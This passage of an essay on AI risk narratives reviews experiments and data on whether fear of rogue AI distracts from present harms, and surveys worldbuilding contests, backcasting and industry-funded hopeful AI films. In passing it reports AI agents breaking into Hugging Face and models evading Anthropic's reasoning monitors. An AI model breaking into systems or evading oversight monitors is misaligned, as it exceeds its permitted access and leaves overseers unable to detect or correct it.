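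In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

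Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on up to three measures: whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The existential headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

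The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
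| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant. If people had a fixed amount of attention for AI risks, most of the changes should have been decreases. The results fit better with the idea that worrying about one AI risk has no effect on worry about another, or slightly increases it.

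The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The obvious explanation is that a biased hiring program may seem less serious to someone who has just read about extinction. But the fall was probably a fluke, because it didn't recur in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Even so, the paper's title is more definite than its results. Hoes and Gilardi write that they did not find "consistent evidence" of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

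In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Giving human extinction roughly the same score as biased software is odd, so some participants may not have taken the question literally.

The experiments have two larger limits as a test of crowding out. Participants read a few headlines and answered immediately, but critics worry about years of coverage. The rating scale also let participants give every risk a ten, whereas a city council with money for one project has to put one risk first. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank outcomes in the first two experiments, but in the article they test the distraction claim using only the ratings.

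Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the claim. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, said when the paper came out that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also saw little sign of distraction in public policy, where campaigners focused on present harms and those focused on catastrophe had often helped each other unintentionally.

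### What the experiment left out

Hoes and Gilardi's article names bias, misinformation and job losses as the immediate harms. It doesn't mention lost skills or dependence on AI, the risks that opponents of the Terminator story most often say it hides.

The result may not carry over to them. Most people already have a view about losing their job, and five headlines are unlikely to change it. Fewer have thought about whether their doctor could manage without AI software. A worry that faint might be easier to displace, or people might not have it at all. It might also grow, because a report about an AI system that nobody could stop could lead a reader to wonder how much her own office depends on one.

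Hou and colleagues had participants read articles about AI danger but asked them about relying too much on AI only before the reading, so the experiment can't settle whether fear of rogue AI draws attention from other risks.

### How much of the news is about extinction

If existential risk takes up little of the news, it can't crowd out much else. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) extended their work on AI news to 27 countries. Using GPT-4o again, they found 16,312 articles from the same period that reported at least one harm.

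About half of these articles (50.6 per cent) covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9 per cent covered legal harms and violations of rights. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent. That figure may be slightly too high, because human coders agreed with only about three in four of GPT-4o's existential labels. The instructions printed in the paper contain the wrong definition of an existential threat, apparently copied from another category, but the model still found nearly all the cases that the human coders had marked.

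Dependence on AI got even less coverage. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 1,060 reported harms by hand and put ten under over-reliance, 38 under existential risk and 140 under economic risk. If another subject is displacing enfeeblement in the news, it is more likely to be job losses than extinction, because job losses get much more coverage.

These totals don't show whether one subject displaced another, because they cover almost three years. Existential risk got a burst of publicity in the spring of 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google and hundreds of experts and executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. A researcher could check whether the weekly number of articles about over-reliance fell during that burst. Allaham and colleagues had the articles needed to do this, but they compared regions and political leanings rather than months.

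### Searches, grants and laws

Swoboda and colleagues looked for the wider effects that critics describe and judged the distraction claim "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so they are not neutral. Their method is still helpful because they ask whether each supposed effect happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

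Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Technology executives have a great deal of influence over policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who usually got their way by playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues also found little sign that companies talk only about the distant future. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, for example, the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline.

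Public interest in present harms didn't collapse in 2023 either. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google searches on AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew. Adjusted for the general rise of interest in AI, searches for most of these topics show no clear link with searches for existential risk. Searches for copyright were somewhat lower when those for existential risk were higher, but people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

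Grants show a similar pattern. In August 2023, just after the burst of publicity, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. The AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics, since three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally takes up global dangers, just as delegates at a climate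 summit say little about the loss of a local wetland.

This evidence makes it hard to believe that fear of extinction deprived other causes of much attention or money. They may still have lost some, because nobody knows how large the Ford grant would have been without that fear, or what California's legislators would have done with the time they spent on the vetoed bill. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and abusive text from a training set helps with present harms, but on some theories of existential risk it does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a laboratory with one spare engineer has to choose which problem to work on.

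Rogue AI might compete with other risks most directly for research money, since a grant can be spent only once, but few AI researchers put existential risk first. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent were most worried about AI escaping control and threatening human existence. The survey didn't measure funding, though, and a few wealthy donors could still steer a small field such as AI safety. Nobody seems to have checked whether grants for work on rogue AI reduced the money for studying lost skills.

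Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that stories about AI can also narrow the range of policies that governments consider. They compared three texts, one from a group that warns of extinction, one from an advocate of rapid AI development and one from a group concerned with present injustice. The first favours central control and the second rejects regulation, while some scholars in the third camp see reform as futile. The comparison can show what the writers want but not what governments did. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that concern with present harms informed the European Union's AI Act, one of the most important AI laws in the world.

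*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) still lists how fear of rogue AI affects funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. Most of the evidence is from 2023 and 2024, when rogue AI was largely a prediction. Since agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, companies and governments have had a real event to respond to. Engineers who build monitors for runaway agents have less time to work on other risks, and the earlier evidence can't show how large that effect is.

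### When a real danger sounds like a film

Stories about rogue AI could also distract people from the real risk of rogue AI. Kelsey Piper and the Budapest researchers both worried that people would dismiss a real danger because they had seen it in films, and some writers encourage readers to do so. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the technology investor Marc Andreessen, calls for AI development with as little restraint as possible. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that it portrays critics of technology as Luddites or communists, and their views as relics of Frankenstein and the Terminator. Readers who accept the comparison can dismiss the critics without considering whether they are right.

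People who want more regulation have also likened these fears to fiction. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, called the fear of extinction a "ghost story" in June 2023. Hoes summed up the existential threats in her study as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the study on social media.

A risk's resemblance to a film is poor evidence for or against it. Screenwriters chose the machine revolt because it made a good plot, which has no bearing on whether an AI system could escape control. A reader who thinks first of Skynet may overestimate the danger, but still has to look at what the agents did. Warnings about enfeeblement are likely to draw jokes about the passengers in floating chairs in *WALL-E*, but that resemblance is equally poor evidence.

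It is not known how often people dismiss a danger because it sounds like fantasy. In Young and Carpenter's survey, calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" didn't reduce average opposition to them, which hints that the phrase didn't have this effect. But it may have led some people to dismiss the weapons and frightened others, leaving the average unchanged.

Warnings about AI can also fail for reasons unrelated to films. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They think people avoid the thought of death, misjudge the speed of exponential growth, and can't see how the story relates to them. Several of them work for campaign organisations, which know the problem first-hand but also have a new strategy to promote. If the argument is right, campaigners who lead with extinction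 don't draw public attention away from other risks, because they never gain that attention.

### Testing the claim for enfeeblement

The evidence is strongest against the claim that fear of rogue AI draws individuals' attention from other risks, but that evidence covers only a single sitting and harms people already know about. Extinction also did not dominate AI news from 2022 to 2024. No one has tested whether fear of it displaced particular stories, grants or laws. For enfeeblement, no version of the claim that this fear diverts attention has been tested.

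A good experiment on enfeeblement would use Hoes and Gilardi's design but measure a different outcome. Researchers could randomly assign several thousand people to read a factual account of the Hugging Face break-in, the same account under a "Skynet Day" headline, an article about doctors losing skills, or an article about something other than AI. They would then ask each person to write down what worries them about AI before showing anyone a list of risks, because a list would remind people of dependence and hide the effect the researchers are looking for.

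Participants would then divide £100 of research money among five subjects, such as runaway AI agents, lost skills, biased software, road safety and cancer. Readers of the break-in story would presumably give more to runaway agents, and the researchers could see whether that money came from lost skills or from road safety. Those who saw the Skynet headline would also say how much they believed the account, which would test whether the film reference makes a true story harder to believe. The researchers should ask everyone the same questions again a month later, because an effect that fades quickly won't change how a hospital trains its doctors.

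To test this in the news, researchers could compare outlets that covered the break-in for weeks with outlets that barely mentioned it. They could count each outlet's articles about dependence on AI in the six months before July 2026 and the six months after. If fear of rogue AI draws attention away from enfeeblement, the count should have fallen furthest, or risen least, in the outlets that covered the break-in most.

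## Methods for imagining a good future in detail

Critics of the Terminator story need something to replace it with, whether or not it distracts from other risks. The students in Budapest could describe a robot war at length but had only a sentence or two for a good future. If that was because they had no detailed good futures to draw on, someone has to invent some. Several organisations have tried, through contests, television scripts and planning workshops, but researchers disagree about what kind of story people need.

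### Which stories are missing

In the summer of 2020, Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 scholars, in fields from computing to literature, about the stories people tell about AI. The scholars complained that these stories go to two extremes: AI either threatens everybody or solves everything, including political problems that people have failed to solve for decades. Chubb and colleagues called for realistic and nuanced stories about what AI does in ordinary life and what people want from it.

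One of the scholars pointed out that the same technology can detect movement in a drone's video feed and help doctors with hospital scans. A story that followed one program through both uses would be hard to classify as either hopeful or frightening. Another scholar suggested replacing "AI" with "software" in any story and checking whether it still makes sense. For example, "the software misread the scan" makes sense, but "the software wants revenge" doesn't.

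Vicsek and Pinter agree that stories are missing, but want more ambitious ones. They ask for "critical utopias", the literary scholar Tom Moylan's term for imagined good societies that still have faults and conflicts. Such a story would describe a better way of organising society without using technological optimism to hide who loses from it.

A realistic story about hospital software could help a patient ask better questions at her own hospital, but it would not show her a different kind of society. A critical utopia might do that by describing a town where patients elect the people who choose the software, and where the losing side thinks the winners bought the wrong program. It would tell her little about the software her hospital uses now. Because the two kinds of story fill different gaps, only a funder with a small budget would have to choose between them.

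The Budapest interviews give that funder a slight reason to favour ambition. Students who had used ChatGPT drew on that experience when they described a good future, so their descriptions had some of the everyday realism that Chubb and colleagues wanted. But the experience seldom led them to imagine a different society.

Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that ambition also has risks. Wealthy people in rich countries may describe their own wishes as humanity's, and technology firms may use attractive visions to make their plans look better than they are.

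### The Worldbuilding Contest

The Future of Life Institute ran a worldbuilding contest in 2022 that came close to what Vicsek and Pinter want. Worldbuilding, which novelists use to create settings for their plots, means imagining a society in consistent detail, including its history, institutions and daily life. The institute wanted people to do this for the real world in 2045.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches worldbuilding contest with $100,000 in prizes* set out seven ground rules:

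- The year is 2045.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing quickly, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising fast.
- There has been no major war or other global catastrophe.
- The world is not dystopian, and the future looks bright.

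Within these rules, a world had to be plausible and worth wanting, though it didn't have to be the most likely one.

Each team submitted a timeline with two events and one statistic for every year from 2022 to 2045. It also wrote two short stories, each about one day in somebody's life in 2045, answered 14 questions about how its world worked, and made a picture, a video, a piece of music or something similar.

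The timeline is the most useful part of the format because it makes a team explain how the world gets from the present to the good future they imagine. If poverty ends in 2041, the team has to say what happened in 2036 to make that possible, and what caused that.

Several questions were also hard to answer with vague optimism. The institute asked how AGI had stayed safe, how countries had avoided an arms race, and whether one AI system was much more powerful than the rest. It asked for the life expectancy of the richest 1 per cent and the poorest 20 per cent, so a team that claimed everyone had benefited had to give figures. Teams had to say which human rights people enjoyed more than in 2022 and which they enjoyed less.

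But none of the 14 questions asked whether people could still do their work without AI. A team could have won by describing a population that would be helpless in a long power cut. This is a serious omission in a contest meant to improve on the Terminator story, because enfeeblement is one of the main risks that story is said to hide.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams entered, made up of 352 people from 44 countries. The institute chose 20 finalists and invited the public to comment on them before announcing the winners. First prize was $20,000, with two second prizes of $10,000 and several smaller ones. The institute advertised total prize money of $100,000 or more, though the prizes it listed at the launch add up to $70,000 at most.

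The institute had practical reasons for spending the money. It hoped to find policies worth campaigning for, as it had at an earlier worldbuilding event in 2019, and it wanted to improve its warnings. It feared that a vivid picture of disaster makes people reject a technology, however unlikely the disaster is. It needed, but lacked, an equally vivid picture of what people might gain, to give them a reason to accept any risk at all.

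### What the rules take for granted

Commenters on the Future of Life Institute's launch post objected to the rules almost at once. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, followed by changes so large that nobody in 2045 would recognise the balance of power, so he thought no plausible story could follow the rules. Others found it odd to imagine AGI arriving without upsetting relations between countries.

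One of the organisers replied that they wanted a scenario that was interesting "but not too interesting". They had changed one big thing, the arrival of AGI, and kept much of the rest of the world the same, partly because a very rapid takeoff was not guaranteed. The institute also explained, in a note added to the post, that the rules were meant to make entrants work out how the world might avoid wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives.

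That is a reasonable defence of starting from a happy ending. An architect also starts with the finished house and then works out what will hold it up. But teams had too little space for the second step, because they had to explain how AGI had stayed safe and controlled in fewer than 250 words.

The winning world, *To Light*, shows what this leaves out. On a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, its creator, Mako, imagines tests that could reveal an AI system's intentions before its release. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, adds in its notes on the winning worlds that people in *To Light* use the results to win support for slowing AI down. This is a sensible plan if the tests work, but Anthropic's monitors, which read its models' written reasoning, would have missed the models' most serious break-in. A test that reliably reveals an AI system's intentions would solve much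 of the problem of rogue AI, so *To Light* is more useful as a description of what researchers need than as evidence that they will get it.

### A world governed by bets

*Peace Through Prophecy*, one of the two second-prize winners, has institutions that readers can check in some detail. Wagner (2022), one of its makers, described it in *Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*. In this world, people survive the arrival of AGI mainly because their governments become much better at making decisions.

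The improvement begins by accident. In 2024 China encourages its local governments to automate their paperwork with AI. A few provinces go further and use AI to set some tax rates or to work out the costs and benefits of a policy. These provinces do well and others copy them. Other countries soon follow because they don't want to grow more slowly than their rivals.

In one imagined 2045, Americans still elect Congress, but its members mostly debate what the country should aim for instead of passing laws. They express these aims as an index that combines measures such as life expectancy, social trust and national income. People then bet in prediction markets on which proposed laws would raise the index, and the resulting forecasts determine most legislation. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this system and called it futarchy.

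Suppose a bill would require every hospital to test its doctors without AI once a year. Traders bet on how high the index will be in ten years if the bill passes, and separately on how high if it fails. If it fails, everyone who bet on what would happen if it passed gets their money back, and the other bets stand. If the prices imply an index of 104 with the bill and 103 without it, the bill becomes law automatically, without a vote in Congress, as long as it is easy to understand and respects people's rights.

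Even with better government, a crisis breaks out in 2038, when AI systems advising the American and Chinese militaries react to each other's movements in the South China Sea and recommend increasingly aggressive positions. For about a day, each government believes the other is invading. Officials talk and the crisis ends, but it frightens everyone. In 2040 the major powers sign the Delhi Accords, which merge the leading AI projects into one international programme and restrict the supply of advanced chips to everyone else. In 2045 companies can use AI of nearly human ability over a network, but they can't access its code.

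The near-war is the most believable part, and it is much like the danger James Cameron warned of. A scare could also plausibly lead to tighter controls, since OpenAI delayed its main training runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a company pausing its own work for some weeks is a much smaller step than two rival powers permanently giving up their separate AI projects.

Wagner warns readers not to treat any entry in the contest as a reason to think AI will turn out fine, and he doubts the real world will be as lucky as his imagined one. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, one of the makers of *Peace Through Prophecy* said that its ideas were untried and still had many problems to solve.

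A bet on the distant future ties up the bettor's money for years, as a commenter on the launch post pointed out. This weakness matters particularly for enfeeblement. A trader who thinks that AI will slowly ruin doctors' skills might have to wait until 2065 to be paid, so she would probably bet on something else. A law that raised life expectancy for ten years and left hospitals helpless after thirty would do very well in these markets. Congress could reduce the problem by adding a measure of people's unaided skills to the index, but somebody would first have to notice the omission.

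People in this world still vote on what the country should aim for, and those who dislike the result can move to a town or self-governing city with different rules. But they get much less practice at judging laws, because traders with AI research tools do that for them. After twenty years, members of Congress might be no better at spotting a bad forecast than the bookkeeper who had stopped checking her bank statements.

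Some people in this future probably keep more of their working skills than others. Wagner imagines a booming economy in which ambitious people design power plants, and expert builders fly round the world on private jets and work from plans they see in virtual reality. Many others get paid for hobbies, such as hosting parties or competing in sailing races, and nobody has to work for a living.

That pleasant-sounding arrangement recreates the problem of the bus drivers whose strike no longer stops the buses. Voters control the government mainly through an index that their representatives write, and a government that doesn't need the voters' work has less reason to honour that index. Wagner's world is a good candidate for a critical utopia because a reader can find such faults in it, which nobody could do with "better healthcare".

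*Core Central*, another winning world, shared second prize. It has one advanced AI system for the whole world, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine a World*. Scientific American describes another winner, with digital nations that have no territory. Someone who wanted to live in one of these worlds might well hate the other, which is useful if the aim is to start an argument about what people want. The institute says it endorses none of the winning worlds.

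### Television scripts

The Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest called for television pilots rather than a timeline and 14 answers, which few people read for pleasure. Hollywood, Health & Society, a University of Southern California programme that advises screenwriters on factual subjects, ran the contest with the Writers Guild of America East and the Future of Life Institute.

Hollywood, Health & Society (2022) received close to 100 scripts set between 2045 and 2100. Each episode had to deal with racial equity, climate change, peace and the beneficial use of AI. Experienced television writers and producers judged the writing first, then experts on the four subjects scored the remaining scripts. Five finalists each received $7,500, a mentor and expert advice for their revisions.

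Oriana Schwindt won the $20,000 grand prize for *Merryville*, the murder mystery set in a well-run AI town. Hollywood, Health & Society (2023) describes a small Pennsylvania town that has been a model of peace and prosperity for 50 years. Schwindt, who called herself an "inveterate doomer", said she had enjoyed solving society's problems and then introducing "an entirely new set of them". Solving old problems and creating new ones is close to what Vicsek and Pinter mean by a critical utopia, and it gives a television series enough conflict for a season.

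Scientific American describes two other scripts from the contest. In one, AI advisers draw on Indigenous knowledge to help run a more sustainable society. In the other, AI has moved factories and heavy industry off the planet, and the land is recovering. The students in Budapest imagined smaller changes, such as a robot that does the dishes.

The contest was cheap by television standards. The prizes came to $57,500. The Future of Life Institute's grant page for its *University of Southern California* award lists $170,000 for Hollywood, Health & Society, and that grant also covered work on nuclear weapons and irresponsible uses of AI. But a pilot script needs a studio to reach an audience, and neither announcement of the winners named one.

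### Courses, maps and memes

The Future of Life Institute also worked with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, to make a free online course on worldbuilding. The Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future* introduces the course, in which students learn to imagine how AI could affect government, the economy and everyday life. Guest lecturers include Ada Palmer, a historian and science fiction novelist, and Hannah Ritchie of the website Our World in Data.

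Emilia Javorsky told Scientific American that her institute was also developing scenario maps, which would show where AI could lead over the long run and which decisions would change its course. Artists and writers would then turn the routes into stories. Unlike a single imagined world, such a map could show bad futures next to good ones and mark where they diverge. On a map of medicine, for example, one fork might come when hospitals decide whether trainees still learn to read X-rays themselves.

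The Foresight Institute has its own programme of hopeful futures, called Existential Hope, which ran a worldbuilding challenge for 2045. *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* describes the winner, *Cities of Orare*, in which AI-powered prediction markets improve democracy and economic policy. This is strikingly similar to *Peace Through Prophecy*. Entrants could propose any idea, so it is a little suspicious that two of the most successful entries in two contests relied on the same one. Prediction markets are very popular among people who worry about AI risk but not especially popular elsewhere, and the contests seem to have drawn heavily on that group.

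Existential Hope held another challenge in 2026. Its judges looked for imagination, a believable route from the present, a world whose parts fit together, and a future that is good without being naive. Entrants could build their worlds step by step with the help of an AI avatar. This makes the contest easier to enter, but entrants who let the avatar do the hard parts will get little practice at imagining a future and may end up with one much like everyone else's.

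The programme has also tried a format much shorter than a 24-year timeline. The Foresight Institute's *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* offered $10,000 for the best meme about a good and scientifically grounded future. Some of the students in Budapest had learned the machine takeover plot from internet jokes, so a good future that people can pass on in one picture might reach more people than one that needs 14 answers. The picture would have to leave out nearly everything that makes a future worth arguing about.

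Vicsek and Pinter also list a participatory worldbuilding workshop at the 2026 FAccT conference, an academic meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The workshop could therefore bring in researchers who work on bias and workers' rights rather than on catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute still encourages frightening stories too. It later ran a contest for creative work that explains superintelligence and its risks. Its *Superintelligence Imagined* reports that the judges liked one short film, *Writing Doom*, so much that the institute added a $20,000 grand prize for it, the same amount it had paid for the best world of 2045.

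### Working backwards

Worldbuilders can decide for themselves how the world gets from the present to 2045, but in backcasting, working out that path is the main task. A backcaster chooses a future and asks what would have to happen first, whereas a forecaster asks where present trends lead. A town that forecasts its traffic for 2045 will probably plan a wider road, but if it starts from a street where children cycle to school, it may find that it has to stop building car parks next year.

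Köves, Feher and colleagues (2024), in *Entangled AI*, applied the method to AI in Hungary. In the summer of 2022 they held two one-day workshops with 16 people who had some professional connection to AI or technology, including developers, academics, a lawyer and a journalist. The work had four stages.

1. For an hour, participants wrote short headlines from an ideal future.
2. They discussed these for five hours in small groups, changing groups as they went. The researchers then combined the results into a single written vision, which participants revised before the next workshop.
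3. In the second workshop, small groups set goals for 2060 in four areas and spent four hours working out what would have to happen by 2050, 2040 and 2025 to reach them.
4. The researchers then drew a map of how the parts of the vision affected one another, using the arguments that participants had made.

The participants imagined AI as part of a system in which AI, people, society and nature all affect one another. Köves and colleagues named this "entangled AI", borrowing a term from quantum physics. People in this future can choose not to use AI, and anyone can inspect how it works because it is open source. Communities of experts continue to guide its development even though it could develop itself. People must not become so dependent on it that it harms them psychologically, so the panel considered enfeeblement, which the contest questions had left out.

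The vision sets out many values but few mechanisms for achieving them. Participants agreed, for example, that the profit motive would have to become weaker, but they didn't explain who would bring this about, and it is one of the hardest political changes to make. The article also describes its future in much more detail than the steps towards it. In *Peace Through Prophecy*, by contrast, the institutions are ingenious, but getting to them depends on luck.

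Backcasting got the panel to describe a different society, which most of the Budapest students had not managed in their interviews. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the panelists were experts with two days for the task, while the students had less than an hour and no preparation. Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, and Lilla Vicsek, who worked on both studies, has used it.

### An illustration: a clinic in 2045

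The following invented example applies backcasting to one small part of a good future, a clinic whose doctors use AI without losing their skills.

In 2045 the clinic takes about 60 X-rays a day, and AI software reads all of them. For six of them, chosen at random, a doctor writes down what she sees before the software shows her its answer. Each one takes her about two minutes, or 12 minutes a day in total. On two days a year the clinic switches the software off, books fewer patients and has its doctors read every X-ray. The doctors can still read an X-ray on their own as accurately as their predecessors could in 2027.

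A planner now asks what must already be true for this to work, and keeps asking until she reaches the present.

| Year | What has to be true | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Every clinic has to set aside time for unaided reading, and insurers pay for it | Health ministry and insurers |
| 2035 | New doctors have to pass an exam in reading X-rays without software | Medical colleges |
| 2030 | Colleges have agreed to the exam, because hospitals have published figures on how skills change | Colleges and hospitals |
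| 2027 | Hospitals have measured their doctors' unaided skill and bought software that can hide its answer | Hospital managers |

The dates are worked out backward from 2045. A doctor with ten years' experience in 2045 qualifies in 2035, so the exam has to exist by then. Her training takes about five years, so the colleges have to agree to the exam by 2030. They are unlikely to agree without evidence, and hospitals can't show that a skill has declined unless they measured it beforehand. The most urgent step in the plan is therefore for managers to test their doctors now, while most of them still read X-rays without help.

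The rule for 2040 exists because clinics compete. A clinic that saved even twelve minutes a day could charge slightly less, and its rivals would be tempted to follow.

A careless version of this future would leave out the days when the doctor and the software disagree. If the clinic always follows the software, the doctor's skill makes no difference to the patient, but always following the doctor means some patients will suffer for the sake of her dignity, particularly if the software is right nine times out of ten. The clinic could send every disagreement to a second doctor and record who turned out to be right. After a few years, the record might show that the doctors hardly ever catch a mistake. Their skill would then be worth keeping only as a reserve, in case the software fails or its supplier triples the price.

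Patients would disagree about whether that is a good enough reason to pay for 12 minutes a day. A story about the clinic could begin with that argument, and it wouldn't need a villain or a murder.

### Who takes part, and who hears about it

The people who have designed these futures are few and rather alike. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge announced in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) that its joint team with the city's Leverhulme Centre had won second prize. The Leverhulme Centre had also helped to run the Royal Society's workshops on AI stories. Namgyal and Hanschke, two doctoral students in AI at Bristol, were part of a team of five that won third place. All 16 members of the Hungarian panel were white and 15 were men. Köves and colleagues regret this and say it reflects who works on AI in Hungary.

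This matters because the organisers want to learn what kind of future people would like, as well as find clever ideas. Anyone can have a good idea for testing AI, but a researcher in Cambridge has no special knowledge of what people would like. A night nurse might care less about prediction markets than about whether AI would let her work days. The contest's 44 countries are a start, but the number of countries doesn't show what jobs the entrants had.

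Backcasting would be fairly easy to open to the public. The Hungarian workshops took about ten hours in all, and a city could replace the 16 experts with residents chosen by lot. Technical advisers could answer questions and say when a step was impossible. Vicsek and Pinter also want people with little power to have a real say, and they note that such exercises mostly stay within universities and expert meetings.

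Few people outside those circles seem to have come across the results. When the Future of Life Institute launched its contest, it was still debating how to reach a larger audience and was considering asking film-makers to adapt the winning worlds. In 2023 the institute released *Imagine a World*, a podcast of interviews with the creators of eight of them. Neither the institute nor Hollywood, Health & Society appears to have published figures on how many people heard or read any of these futures.

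The institute's film *Slaughterbots* drew millions of views, but anyone who wants to know how *Peace Through Prophecy* avoids a war has to listen to a long interview or read the entry itself. The students in Budapest are unlikely to do either, so they will probably keep taking their ideas of the future from existing films until someone makes one about a place like Merryville.

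## Paying for optimistic films and publishing optimistic visions

A film about a place like Merryville would need a studio and several million dollars. The non-profit contests spent far less, but technology companies and their investors have begun to pay for hopeful stories on a larger scale. Since 2025 Google has commissioned short films that portray AI more favorably, and in September 2026 a contest that Google supports awarded $2.5 million in production funding to a film about a gentle AI. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also published optimistic essays about the future of AI. So far the best-known films are each about one family and one machine, and the essays contain little about how ordinary people would keep any power.

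### Optimism to order before ChatGPT

In 2011 the novelist Neal Stephenson complained in his essay *Innovation Starvation* that the United States had lost the ability to get big things done. He thought science fiction could help by giving engineers something definite to aim at. He started Project Hieroglyph to bring writers together with scientists and engineers, and Arizona State University took it up. The project's anthology, *Hieroglyph*, came out in 2014. Stephenson's story in it is about building a steel tower 20 kilometres high, an idea he worked out with a structural engineer.

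In 2017, Peter Diamandis's XPRIZE foundation ran a short story contest called Seat 14C. *XPRIZE Enlists Science Fiction Advisors to Dream Bigger* (Hsu, 2017) describes the contest, which asked for 2,000 to 4,000 words about a flight from Tokyo to San Francisco that lands 20 years late, in 2037. XPRIZE said it would judge stories partly on "alignment with a techno-optimistic view of the future", so a writer who expected 2037 to be worse was at a disadvantage. The advisers who were to choose the winner included Margaret Atwood, best known for her dystopian novel *The Handmaid's Tale*. The prize was a $10,000 trip to Tokyo. Hsu pointed out that people often have very different ideas about what would make the future better, a problem no judging panel could fix.

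### What Google pays for

Google announced its AI on Screen programme in 2025 with Range Media Partners, a talent management and production company. According to Google's *A short film program to explore AI on screen*, the partners would commission short films over 18 months and hoped to develop some into features. Film-makers send ideas to Range. The invitation is fairly open, since the partners want stories about the "emotional and ethical dilemmas" of living with intelligent machines and welcome thrillers. In the announcement, Google doesn't give a budget or say who has the final word on a script.

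Google's *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute* describes these films as "about AI, not made with AI". The Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood isn’t ready for AI. These people are diving in anyway* (2025) says more bluntly that they were meant to help AI overcome its "massive public relations problem".

Michael Keaton directed and stars in the first film, *Sweetwater*, which his son Sean Douglas wrote. A man visits his childhood home and meets a hologram of his dead mother, a celebrity played by Kyra Sedgwick. Google's *AI on Screen premiere* says the meeting forces him to face his unresolved grief. Book and Film Globe's *Google’s AI Oscar-Bait Is Not the Only Place* adds that an obsessed fan built the slightly glitchy hologram, which shows the son round the house like a museum guide. After a premiere in New York, the film had a few screenings in December 2025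 for likely Academy Awards voters, with no plans for streaming. It has since played at festivals, but few members of the public can have seen it.

Google's second commission, *Lucid*, is about a couple who are desperate to escape their lives and risk everything on a device for sharing dreams. That could easily be an episode of *Black Mirror*, one of the titles Diamandis complains about. When *Sweetwater* premiered, Google described *Lucid* as "coming soon".

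Google and Range also run a broader initiative called 100 Zeros, which became public in May 2025 when Business Insider reported that Google wanted film and television projects that would promote a positive view of its products. Google replied that 100 Zeros was "not a new studio" but a way to help film-makers use technologies such as AI, according to Engadget's *Google is reportedly getting back into film and TV* (2025). In its first known project, the initiative helped to pay for the marketing of *Cuckoo*, a horror film unrelated to hopeful futures. ETCentric's *Google Launches Initiative for Positive Film, TV Views on Tech* predicted some product placement, such as a character with an Android phone instead of an iPhone, but reported that Google cared more about how people, particularly young people, see technology in general.

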